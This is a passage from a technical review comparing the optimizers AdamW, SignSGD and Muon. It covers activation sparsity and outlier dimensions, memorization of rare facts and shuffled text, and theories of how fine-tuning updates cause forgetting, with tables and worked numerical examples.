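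None of this affects the comparison of AdamW, SignSGD and Muon, but it reduces the evidence to a single contrast between two sign-like optimizers and Muon. Many differences between them could explain that contrast. One of the best documented is that Adam's steps depend on the coordinate axes.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

A gradient of (4, 3) gives a SignSGD step along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is along the new first axis, which is (4, 3) in the old coordinates. The step direction therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. A plain gradient step is along (4, 3) either way.

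*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out which optimizers depend on the basis used for the inputs. For rules that use only the current gradient G, the step rotates with the inputs exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. Rotating the inputs turns G into GQ for some rotation Q but leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, so a step of this form is also multiplied by Q. The steps of plain gradient descent and Muon rotate with the inputs, while those of Adam, SignSGD and several related optimizers do not. A version of Adam with one shared scale for all the weights does rotate with the inputs, so the dependence comes from rescaling each weight separately and not from adaptive step sizes in general.

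Singh also tested this inside attention heads. A head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating both together changes the weights but not the model's function. Pairs of models that differed only by such rotations behaved identically under gradient descent. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as models that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent.

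The same dependence can put large values in particular coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-weight model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, defined as coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. This was surprising because linear layers can compensate for any rotation of the residual stream.

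Kurtosis provides a more general test. Features that point in random directions give coordinates with a nearly Gaussian distribution and a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

They then ruled out two possible causes:

1. **Normalization.** Standard LayerNorm treats coordinates separately in two small ways. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike left the outliers as strong as before, or stronger.
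2. **Rounding errors.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could favour keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than retraining from a different random start did. Training with fixed random rotations around each layer did no harm either.

That left Adam as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. The direct test is to train the same model with an optimizer whose updates do not depend on the choice of basis, such as SGD with momentum. In a 12-million-weight model trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps.

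The training runs with rotations are the most relevant to how models store knowledge. In one model, all layers shared the same rotated coordinates, while the residual stream kept its own. The activations had heavy tails in the layers' coordinates and a kurtosis of 3 in the residual stream's. The vectors are the same in both, but ρ would be lower in the layers' coordinates and about 0.80 in the residual stream's. In another model, each layer had its own random rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared everywhere. Both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one. If sparse residual stream activations were important for storing knowledge, removing them should have raised the loss.

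### What outliers do to the ratio

Outlier dimensions could produce much of the gap in ρ between AdamW and Muon, even if the number of active ordinary coordinates stays the same. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers that help estimate the size of this effect. The paper computes the root-mean-square value of each coordinate over many tokens, then takes the kurtosis of these values, which is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and d if a single coordinate dominates.

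They trained a 125-million-weight language model with the settings below. Each row changes one setting and keeps the earlier changes, except that the final row returns Adam's ε to its earlier value. The constant ε limits how much Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. SOAP computes a rotation from the gradients during training, runs AdamW in the rotated coordinates, and then rotates the step back.

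The last two columns are estimates for a vector of 768 coordinates. One is the ρ that would result if a single outlier caused all the kurtosis and the other coordinates were Gaussian. The other is the smallest possible root-mean-square cosine between two tokens' vectors.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Kurtosis | ρ with one outlier | Smallest typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, learning rate 0.0004 | 16.00 | 25.6 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
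| Without dropout | 15.53 | 46.7 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 15.40 | 61.4 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Larger ε | 15.19 | 43.6 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| SOAP | 14.80 | 5.1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

A vector with no outliers would have ρ = 0.80, so the outliers alone could lower ρ by about 0.1 in the AdamW models, about the difference between a Gaussian and a Laplace vector. Rotating the optimizer's coordinates removed most of the outliers and gave the best perplexity of the five.

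The outliers in Liu and colleagues' models may well have been larger. Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.003, three times the highest rate in the table, and He and colleagues found that higher learning rates made outliers worse in every architecture they compared. Liu and colleagues also kept GPT-2's normalization layers. He and colleagues greatly reduced the outliers by removing such layers and making other changes to keep training stable. Rerunning the sparsity measurements with a lower AdamW learning rate would show how much of the gap between the optimizers depends on that rate.

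Outliers can also explain how dense outputs become sparse inputs. GPT-2-small has 12 transformer layers, so 24 attention and MLP outputs are added to the residual stream. Suppose that each output vector is standard Gaussian except for one coordinate, the same one each time, which equals 5. Each output has ρ = 0.79 and looks dense. In the sum, the shared coordinate is 120 and the others have a standard deviation of about 4.9, so ρ falls to 0.62. This fits the experiment with independent rotations. When each layer had its own axes, the layers could not add to the same coordinate, and the outliers mostly vanished.

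However, outliers in the residual stream directly affect only two of the four inputs. If ρ fell from 0.80 to 0.60 at the query-key-value and up projections and stayed the same at the other two, the average over the four would fall by 0.10. A larger gap, or a clear gap at the down projection's input, would need another cause. Liu and colleagues report only ρ. The Gini index, or ρ recalculated without the largest coordinates, would show whether outliers explain the gap.

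The table's last column matters for interference because tokens that share an outlier coordinate overlap. He and colleagues derive an identity implying that, for vectors of equal length, the mean squared cosine between tokens is at least the kurtosis divided by d. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-weight model, the kurtosis passed 1,000 and the average correlation between tokens passed 0.8.

### Memorizing shuffled text

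Liu and colleagues tested storage in a separate experiment. They took 40 million tokens of OpenWebText, cut them into blocks of 1,024 and shuffled the tokens in about half the blocks. A shuffled block has the same words but no grammar or meaning, so a model can reproduce its order only by memorizing it. They trained the same GPT-2-sized architecture on the mixture with Muon, AdamW and SGD, choosing the learning rate for each optimizer that gave the best accuracy on the clean text.

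To measure memorization, they gave the model 128 tokens from a training block and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original exactly.

| Optimizer | Clean, 1 token | Clean, 16 tokens | Shuffled, 1 token | Shuffled, 16 tokens | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 25.4% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 29.7% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 40.8% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 2.310 |

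Muon memorized more shuffled text than AdamW and slightly less clean text. Averaged over the two kinds of text, it predicted 77 percent of single tokens correctly, compared with 73 percent for AdamW and 63 percent for SGD. It also began to memorize shuffled text earlier in training.

The clean results are harder to interpret than the shuffled ones because reproducing 16 tokens of a web page exactly requires both memory and grammar. Liu and colleagues think the optimizers differ in how they learn. In their view, Muon's steps change the weights in nearly every direction at once, which makes rote learning easy, and the model starts to memorize before it has fully learned the patterns in the clean text. They suggest this could explain why Muon loses its advantage when they fine-tune on mathematics.

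Another experiment complicates the suggestion that AdamW is better at finding patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers to follow a cycle in steps of different lengths, with some step lengths left out of training. Adam and AdamW behaved differently from Muon, but they also seemed to miss what the different step lengths had in common.

If sparser activations stored more, AdamW should have memorized more shuffled text than Muon, but it memorized less. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that denser activations store more. SGD has no preference for particular axes, so its activations should be about as dense as Muon's, at least in the residual stream, yet it memorized the least. Liu and colleagues did not include SGD in their sparsity comparison or measure ρ in the models trained on shuffled text, so this experiment does not test their assumed link between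 activations and storage.

### Rare facts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, used a more natural kind of knowledge. They wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and turned them into questions and answers. The training data covered 32,768 people. One person had 196,608 question-answer pairs, while the 16,384 rarest had six each. They scored a 160-million-weight model by the share of answers whose first token it got right.

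The table below shows results for three of the rarer groups after 10,000 training steps. For the last column, Muon trained only the attention value and output matrices and the MLP block, while Adam trained the query and key matrices.

| Pairs per person | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum | Muon on part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.294 | 0.998 |
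| 6 | 0.976 | 0.264 | 0.126 | 0.954 |

Muon and Adam both learned the people who appeared often in the training data, but Muon did far better on the rarest. The hybrid nearly matched full Muon, whereas using Muon only for queries and keys raised the score on the rarest people to only 0.286. The layers that benefited from Muon are the ones earlier researchers treated as the model's memory.

These scores compare the optimizers after a fixed number of steps, so they partly measure how fast each model learns. After 2,000 steps, Muon scored 0.140 on the rarest people and Adam scored 0.090. Adam's score for people with 96 pairs rose from 0.312 after 2,000 steps to 1.000 after 10,000, and its score for the rarest people might also have risen with more training. The experiment shows that Muon stores rare facts sooner, but it doesn't establish how much each model could eventually store.

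Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the gradient. If a matrix stores each fact as a link from one input vector to one output vector, common facts produce strong directions in the gradient and rare facts produce weak ones. Muon makes all these directions nearly equal in strength.

In the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), suppose the direction (1, 1) carries a fact with a weight of 4 in the training data, and (1, −1) carries a fact with a weight of 2. Muon strengthens both facts equally, while SignSGD strengthens only the more common one. If the facts instead used the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with matching outputs, the gradient would have rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and SignSGD would strengthen both facts equally, as Muon does.

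The trained weights also differ as this explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues found that the singular values of Muon's weight matrices were more evenly distributed than those of Adam's. Liu and colleagues measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It averaged 115 in their fully pretrained Muon model and 66 in the AdamW model. The Muon model also had a lower loss on held-out web text, 2.974 against 3.010.

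For a simplified one-layer model, Wang and colleagues proved that a single Muon step learns common and rare facts almost equally well, however their vectors are arranged. SignSGD, which stood in for Adam, can also learn facts evenly if they use entirely separate coordinates. If the facts share coordinates, in some arrangements it learns some facts well and others much less well. In a simulation with 999 facts, where a fifth of the facts made up 80 percent of the data, SignSGD learned about as evenly as Muon when the facts used separate coordinates and about as unevenly as plain gradient descent when they shared them.

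This result gives sparsity the clearest role of any in this section. Under a sign-like optimizer, sparse inputs help store facts evenly if each fact uses its own coordinates. A low ρ does not show that facts use separate coordinates, and outlier dimensions violate this condition.

Facts in real models may seldom have separate coordinates. Wang and colleagues recorded MLP activations for 3,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and found average angles close to 90 degrees between them. But perpendicular vectors can still share every coordinate, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do, and SignSGD can neglect the rarer fact when two facts overlap in this way.

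## The theory of when a weight update disturbs stored knowledge

A fine-tuning update ΔW changes a linear layer's response to an input x by ΔWx. The layer keeps what it learned in pretraining if this change stays small for pretraining inputs. Several theories use this idea to predict how much a model will forget after an update. In these theories, whether activation sparsity matters depends on the signs of the activations, the optimizer, and whether different inputs use the same coordinates.

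### A formula for forgetting

Liu and colleagues start from the loss on pretraining text, L. Write θ₀ for all the pretrained weights and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. To second order,

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ∇L·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ.

Here ∇L is the gradient at θ₀, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Six approximations turn this into a formula about activations:

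1. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that higher-order terms do not matter.
2. Pretraining ended close to a minimum of the loss, so the gradient term is near zero.
3. Changes to different layers do not interact, so the forgetting of the whole model is the sum over its layers.
4. The average of ggᵀ can replace H, where g is a layer's gradient for one token, written as a single long vector.
5. The gradient of a linear layer is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the output. The average of δδᵀ and the average of xxᵀ can therefore replace the average of their combined product.
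6. The loss is equally sensitive to every output coordinate, so the δ part becomes a constant.

What remains, up to a constant factor, is

forgetting ≈ ½ E‖ΔWx‖₂²,

where E is the average over pretraining tokens. Forgetting is then half the mean squared change in the layer's output on pretraining text.

Replacing the Hessian with gradients is one of the weaker steps. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) used the Fisher information matrix, which averages ggᵀ over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Liu and colleagues use the gradient of the actual pretraining loss, which gives the empirical Fisher, the uncentred covariance of the observed gradients (*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, 2023). *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*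 (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) showed that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. For example, the loss ½(w − 3)² has a curvature of 1 everywhere, but at w = 3 its gradient is zero, and so is the empirical Fisher.

Martens and Grosse call the separation of inputs from gradients "a major approximation", though it reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix in a small network that classified digits. Without this step and the equal-sensitivity step, the formula would be ½E[(δ·ΔWx)²], which counts a change in output only where the loss is sensitive to it. Suppose half the tokens have x = (1, 0) and δ = 0, and the other half have x = (0, 1) and δ = 1. The expectation is then 0 for a unit change to the first weight and ½ for a unit change to the second. After the separation, it is ¼ for either weight.

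Averaging over all pretraining tokens can also hide the loss of rare facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the method of Martens and Grosse to rank directions in the MLP weights of OLMo-2 7B by curvature. Each memorized passage has sharply curved directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look flat on average. At the input of one MLP block, the flatter half of the directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text. Removing the flat directions suppressed verbatim recitation but also harmed fact recall and arithmetic. The model could still reason logically and answer questions when the prompt contained the facts. A fine-tuning update along these directions could therefore erase facts while barely raising the average loss.

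### Overlap between inputs

A plain gradient step on a fine-tuning token with input x′ and output gradient δ′ shifts the response to a pretraining input x by −ηδ′(x′·x). Putting this into the formula gives

forgetting ≈ ½ η² ‖δ′‖₂² E[(x′·x)²].

The dot product depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so ρ does not appear.

After many plain gradient steps, every row of ΔW is a weighted sum of fine-tuning inputs, and some methods use this fact to prevent forgetting. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) sampled each layer's inputs after a network had learned a task and found the directions that accounted for most of the inputs' summed squares. While training on the next task, they removed the part of each gradient along those directions. The directions need not line up with coordinates, so the method does not require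 sparse activations.

The method requires inputs that leave some directions free. *TRGP* (2022) shows that if the inputs of two tasks occupy perpendicular subspaces, the method prevents interference without slowing learning. Otherwise, the restriction can make the new task harder to learn. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), such methods work poorly or fail when the input spaces overlap substantially. Overlap is likely in language models, because fine-tuning text shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with pretraining text.

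### When the ratio predicts overlap

The ratio does predict overlap if no coordinate is negative and inputs use their coordinates independently. Take two such vectors and shuffle the coordinates of one at random. Each coordinate of x then meets each coordinate of x′ with probability 1/d, so the average dot product is ‖x‖₁‖x′‖₁/d. Dividing by the l2 norms gives

expected cosine = ρ(x) × ρ(x′),

or ρ² if both vectors are equally sparse. This overlap arises because products of non-negative numbers cannot cancel.

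If each coordinate has a random sign, the products cancel on average, so the expected cosine is zero for any ρ. The average squared cosine, which determines forgetting, is then exactly 1/d. The last column below shows its square root for d = 768.

| Magnitudes of both vectors | ρ | Expected cosine, no negative values | Typical size of cosine, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
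| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.036 |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
| Rectified Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.036 |
| 10 percent equal, the rest zero | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.036 |

In transformers, only the down projection in ReLU-type models receives inputs with no negative values. In T5-Base, 3 percent of neurons were active on average, so the down-projection inputs of two typical tokens would have an expected cosine of at most about 0.03 if their active neurons were unrelated. Liu and colleagues measured ρ in models that use SwiGLU, whose neurons can be negative. The other linear layers also receive inputs with both signs, so the ρ² rule does not apply to any of the inputs they measured.

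Shared outlier dimensions also break the rule, since they can push the cosine of two sparse vectors close to 1.

### The disturbance from a sign-type step

ρ appears again when every weight moves by the same amount c, as in SignSGD. Let W have m rows and n columns. The l2 size of the update, the square root of its summed squares, is c√(mn). The update disturbs x most if the signs in each row match the signs of x. Each output coordinate then moves by c‖x‖₁, so the output as a whole moves by c√m‖x‖₁. An unrestricted update of the same l2 size could move the output by c√(mn)‖x‖₂. The ratio of the two is

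c√m‖x‖₁ / (c√(mn)‖x‖₂) = ρ(x).

For updates of equal l2 norm, the largest disturbance a sign-type step can cause is therefore ρ(x) times the largest that any step can cause. For example, in a layer with four inputs and one output, a sign-type step of l2 norm 1 changes each weight by ½. If x = (2, 0, 0, 0), then ρ = 0.5, and the sign-type step changes the output by 1, while the step (1, 0, 0, 0) changes it by 2. If x = (1, 1, 1, 1), then ρ = 1, and a sign-type step can change the output by 2, the maximum for any step of this size.

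This protection applies only to the worst case. If the signs of the step are unrelated to x, the typical disturbance is c√m‖x‖₂, which does not depend on ρ. In the example, the output for (2, 0, 0, 0) always moves by 1, while the output for (1, 1, 1, 1) moves by between 0 and 2, with a root-mean-square change of 1.

A fair comparison must also account for how much each step lowers the fine-tuning loss. To first order, a sign-type step lowers it by only ρ(G) times as much as a plain gradient step of the same l2 size, where G is the weight gradient. To match the plain step's reduction, the sign-type step must be 1/ρ(G) times as large, so its worst disturbance becomes ρ(x)/ρ(G) times the largest disturbance the plain step could cause. Sparse pretraining inputs therefore lower the worst case only if they are sparser than the fine-tuning gradient. For a single token, ρ(G) = ρ(δ′) × ρ(x′), so there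 is no advantage if old and new inputs are equally sparse. Summing over many tokens can create an advantage by making the gradient denser.

If W is square and all singular values of Muon's step equal c′, the step moves the output by exactly c′‖x‖₂ for every input x, however sparse. A sign-type step with the same l2 size and unrelated signs typically moves the output by the same amount.

Sign-type steps also change which inputs interfere. After a SignSGD step on one token x′, the response to x shifts in proportion to sign(x′)·x instead of x′·x, so very small activations in x′ count as much as large ones. For example, with x′ = (5, 0.1, 0) and x = (0, 5, 0), a plain gradient step shifts the response to x by 2 percent as much as the response to x′. A SignSGD step shifts it by 98 percent as much, because it moves the second weight as far as the first. The weights of Swish neurons that barely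 respond to a token therefore move as far as those of strongly active neurons. Averaging gradients over many tokens weakens this effect, because larger contributions from other tokens can outweigh the small ones.

### Fitting a single example

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, studied a layer that learns to map one input x to one target y, starting from zero weights. Many matrices satisfy Wx = y, and the optimizers choose different ones:

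- SignSGD reaches W = y·sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁, whose largest weight is as small as possible.
- Muon reaches W = yxᵀ / ‖x‖₂², whose largest singular value is as small as possible.

The spectral norm (largest singular value) of the first solution is √k‖y‖₂/‖x‖₁, where k is the number of nonzero coordinates of x. The spectral norm of the second is ‖y‖₂/‖x‖₂. The ratio of the first norm to the second is √k‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁, which equals 1/ρ(x) when x has no zeros.

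For x = (5, 1, 1, 1) and a target of 1, SignSGD gives the solution (1, 1, 1, 1)/8 and Muon gives (5, 1, 1, 1)/28. Both produce the correct output. Their spectral norms are 0.25 and 0.19, a ratio of 1.32, which is the reciprocal of ρ(x) = 0.76. SignSGD gives the three small coordinates the same weight as the large one, which makes its solution larger than Muon's, and the ratio grows as the input becomes sparser. This runs against the idea that sparse activations suit sign-type optimizers.

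Fine-tuning from pretrained weights W₀ works the same way. Let r be the gap between the new target and the current response W₀x′. SignSGD closes the gap by adding r·sign(x′)ᵀ/‖x′‖₁, and Muon by adding rx′ᵀ/‖x′‖₂². The response to an old input x then shifts by r times a factor:

- sign(x′)·x / ‖x′‖₁ for SignSGD;
- x′·x / ‖x′‖₂² for Muon.

The table gives the typical size of this factor for vectors of 768 coordinates. Each vector is standard Gaussian, except that in the last two rows one coordinate equals 100.

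| Old and new inputs | SignSGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| No large coordinate | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Large coordinate in different places | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| Large coordinate in the same place | 0.15 | 0.93 |

When the inputs have no large coordinate, SignSGD disturbs unrelated inputs about 1.25 times (1/ρ) as much as Muon. When the inputs share a large coordinate, Muon's correction changes the old response almost as much as the new one, while SignSGD's changes it far less. The better optimizer differs between the last two rows, even though ρ is 0.25 in both.

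AdamW-trained models tend to have outlier dimensions that many tokens share. The last row therefore suggests a reason AdamW might fine-tune such models with less forgetting. This explanation doesn't require AdamW to limit the l1 norm of activations. However, the gradient for a single example has only one nonzero singular value, so Muon's step points the same way as a plain gradient step. With thousands of tokens, Muon shrinks the outlier's direction relative to the others, so its disadvantage could be much smaller.

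Qu and colleagues also derived two upper limits on the damage to the old response. One depends on the largest weight change and the l1 norm of x, and SignSGD minimizes it. The other depends on the spectral norm of the change and the l2 norm of x, and Muon minimizes it. The actual damage depends on the pretraining optimizer only through r, so this model does not establish that using the same optimizer for pretraining and the later update reduces forgetting. Qu and colleagues did find a disadvantage to switching optimizers in their experiments, but they describe a theoretical explanation as an open problem.

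### A theorem about matching optimizers

Liu and colleagues applied their forgetting formula to the (α, β) family of optimizers, in which AdamW is (1, ∞) and Muon is (2, 2). They proved (Theorem 1) that if fine-tuning uses the same input norm α₁ as pretraining and an output norm β₂ of at least 2, it causes at most a constant times the least forgetting that any optimizer with β between 1 and 2 can achieve at the same fine-tuning loss.

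The proof rests on the forgetting formula and three further assumptions:

- **Alignment.** An update disturbs pretraining inputs about as much as its size allows, so ‖ΔWx‖ is close to its upper limit ‖ΔW‖‖x‖ in a suitable pair of norms.
- **Linear loss.** The fine-tuning loss falls in proportion to the update, as if all of fine-tuning were one step along the initial gradient.
- **Shaped activations.** The pretraining optimizer determines how the different norms of x compare, and the fine-tuning optimizer does the same for ΔWx.

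Together, these assumptions make forgetting proportional to the squared size of the update, measured with input norm α₁. The optimizer for that norm is built to find the smallest update for a given amount of learning, so it causes the least forgetting. Most of the result therefore depends on the assumptions.

Assuming alignment means taking the worst case as typical. Suppose a sign-type update moves each weight by c, and x is a standard Gaussian vector of 768 coordinates. Each output coordinate can then change by at most c‖x‖₁, or about 613c. If the signs are unrelated to x, the typical change is about 28c. Projection methods reduce the change to nearly zero.

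For AdamW, the assumption about shaped activations requires the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of x to be within constant factors of one another. Then ‖x‖₁ is close to ‖x‖₂, and ρ is near 1/√n for a layer with n inputs. That is 0.036 at 768 inputs, or 0.07 if the l1 norm may be twice the l2 norm. The measured activations are far denser:

| Vector | ρ | ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂ |
|---|---|---|
| What the assumption describes, 768 coordinates | about 0.036 | about 1 |
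| Gaussian with one coordinate of 100, 768 coordinates | 0.25 | 6.8 |
| Laplace, 768 coordinates | 0.71 | 19.7 |
| Neurons of T5-Base, 3,072 coordinates | at most 0.17 | at most 9.6 |

AdamW's inputs are sparser than Muon's, but the assumption requires nearly all of each vector to be in a few coordinates. A constant of 20 would satisfy it at one width, but the theorem's guarantee would then be very loose. The constant must also stay the same as layers get wider, so the effective number of active coordinates cannot grow. In T5, wider MLP blocks had more active neurons, though this count included every nonzero value, however small.

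For Muon, the same assumption requires the l2 norm to be within a constant factor of the largest coordinate, while the l1 norm is about √n times the l2 norm. A dense vector with one outlier fits. A Gaussian vector of 768 coordinates fits less well, because its l2 norm is about eight times its largest coordinate. Outliers are more typical of Adam, so Muon-trained activations probably have them to a lesser degree than the assumption implies.

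The exponent in this assumption also differs between the statement, which has a factor of n^(1/α₁ − 1/α) between squared norms, and the proof, which has n^(2/α₁ − 2/α). The proof's version is correct for a dense vector. For a Muon-trained layer, the stated exponent would make ρ shrink with width, to about 0.19 at 768 inputs, while the proof's exponent would not.

The proof has another gap when β₂ is above 2, which includes AdamW. If an output change has m coordinates of equal size, its squared l2 norm is m times the square of its largest coordinate, but the proof omits this factor of m. For example, suppose a layer has one input, always equal to 1, and four outputs with the fine-tuning gradient (5, 1, 1, 1). A sign-type step changes all four outputs equally and causes 1.75 times as much forgetting as an equally effective step proportional to the gradient. This ratio equals 1/ρ² for that gradient.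 With many outputs and a very sparse gradient, it could approach m. AdamW's guarantee therefore needs a further condition, such as dense output gradients.

For a model pretrained with AdamW, the theorem compares fine-tuning with AdamW and with Muon, because Muon has β = 2. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found that Muon-type methods caused about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW in this case. For a model pretrained with Muon, the theorem does not compare the two optimizers, because AdamW has β = ∞. Experimental results are also less consistent in this case, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that neither optimizer was consistently better.

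The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradient descent, because the l2 norm of a matrix's entries is not one of the (α, β) norms. It concerns only loss on pretraining text at a fixed fine-tuning loss. Less forgetting in this sense doesn't necessarily mean a better model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) found that matching optimizers across stages reduced forgetting without improving final benchmark scores.

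In a remark after the theorem, Liu and colleagues say without proof that LoRA generally cannot reach the best tradeoff because its low-rank update cannot match the ideal one. This is plausible for Muon, whose ideal update usually has full rank, but not in every case. With one training example, the ideal updates of both optimizers have rank one, so LoRA can represent them exactly.

Qu and colleagues argue that switching optimizers does less harm when the LoRA rank is low. They analyze a simplified LoRA in which the matrix A stays fixed and only B trains. In their one-example model, the SignSGD update to B has a spectral norm at most √r times that of the Muon update, where r is the LoRA rank. This limit is 2.8 at rank 8, compared with 32 for full fine-tuning of a layer with 1,024 inputs. At rank 1 the two optimizers make the same update. These limits apply to the update's spectral norm and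 do not directly bound forgetting.

### Older theories of sparse memory

In 1969, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins studied how many memories a network can hold when each new one interferes with the rest. Their network was a grid of on-off connections between input and output lines. To store a pair of patterns, the network switches on every connection between an active input and an active output. At recall, an output fires only if its connections to all the active inputs are on. Each new pair switches on more connections, until wrong outputs begin to fire.

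Suppose the grid has 1,024 lines on each side and we allow about one wrong output per recall. It can store about 7,300 pairs if each pattern has 10 active lines, but about 280 if each has 100. A pattern with 100 active lines contains more information, but the grid still stores about four times as much in total with the sparser patterns.

Misha Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigel'man (1988) found a similar advantage in networks whose neurons all connect to one another. If each memory activates a small fraction a of the neurons, and the learning rule subtracts the average activity, the network can store about 1/(2a ln(1/a)) memories per neuron. At a = 0.01 this is about 11, compared with about 0.14 in the standard network, where each memory activates half the neurons.

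Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls (1991) extended the analysis to neurons with graded firing rates. Their measure of activity is a = ρ², so their theory connects the ratio most directly to storage. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of connections per neuron divided by a ln(1/a). Lowering ρ² from 0.1 to 0.02 would increase capacity about threefold.

In the early 1990s, Robert French applied the idea to forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent. He measured the overlap between two hidden activation vectors by averaging the smaller of the two values at each unit. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), this gives 0.15. He then trained networks to sharpen their activations by raising the most active units and lowering the others. The sharpened networks had less overlap and relearned old associations faster after training on new ones.

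These theories assume conditions that transformers meet only in part:

| Assumption | Transformers |
|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | True at the down projection's input in ReLU-type models, but not in the residual stream or in SwiGLU neurons |
| Inactive units are exactly zero | True in ReLU-type models, and almost never in models with Swish |
| Each memory uses its own random set of units | Plausible for most T5 neurons, which respond to few tokens, but false for outlier dimensions |
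| Storing a memory changes only connections from active units | True for one plain gradient step, but not for Muon, and AdamW also enlarges the steps of weights with tiny gradients |
| A threshold removes small errors at recall | ReLU can do this for neurons, but the residual stream also passes small errors on to later layers |

ReLU-type MLP blocks come closest to these conditions, so the theories say much less about a lower ρ in the residual stream.

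### Dense memories and superposition

Li, Gai and colleagues analysed a memory whose inputs are dense from the start. It stores N facts, each linking a random Gaussian key u to a random Gaussian value v, in a d-by-d matrix W. Given key u_i, the memory scores each possible answer as v_j·(Wu_i) and picks the highest. After one gradient step from zero, the score of a wrong answer j includes the sum, over the other facts k, of

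(v_j·v_k)(u_k·u_i).

This is interference from overlapping keys. As more facts are added at fixed width, the sum varies more and the correct answer stands out less.

Li, Gai and colleagues use the margin-to-spread ratio to measure how easily random changes to the scores could displace the correct answer. The ratio is the gap between the correct score and the average wrong score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. For example, if the correct score is 10 and the wrong scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means the correct answer is less likely to be displaced.

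After one step, gradient descent's margin-to-spread ratio divided by Muon's provably rises with N/d, the number of facts per dimension, once N/d is large, and approaches about 1.18. In simulations of 10,000 steps, Muon had the higher margin-to-spread ratio when there were few facts per dimension, and gradient descent did when there were many. Language models trained with AdamW and Muon showed the same reversal as pretraining data increased, although the theory uses gradient descent in place of AdamW.

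The keys in this model are identical for both optimizers, with ρ of about 0.80, so the difference in robustness comes from how each optimizer combines the facts in the weights, not from activation sparsity. AdamW-trained and Muon-trained models could differ in forgetting for the same reason, even if their activations also differ in sparsity.

Superposition is another reason dense activations can store many things. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress many features into fewer coordinates and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features, in perpendicular directions, when features were often active together. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more features than they had coordinates. The resulting interference was tolerable because two overlapping features were seldom active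 at once.

In one arrangement, five features share two coordinates and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between non-neighbouring ones. A plain gradient step that changes the response to one feature therefore changes the response to its two neighbours by 31 percent as much, and to the other two features by 81 percent as much in the opposite direction. Rotating the pentagon changes ρ for every feature but doesn't change these cosines.

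In this theory, sparsity means that few features are active at once, whatever the value of ρ. If the residual stream works this way, how much a fine-tuning update disturbs stored facts would depend on which feature directions the new text activates.

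## Fine-tuning experiments that measure forgetting

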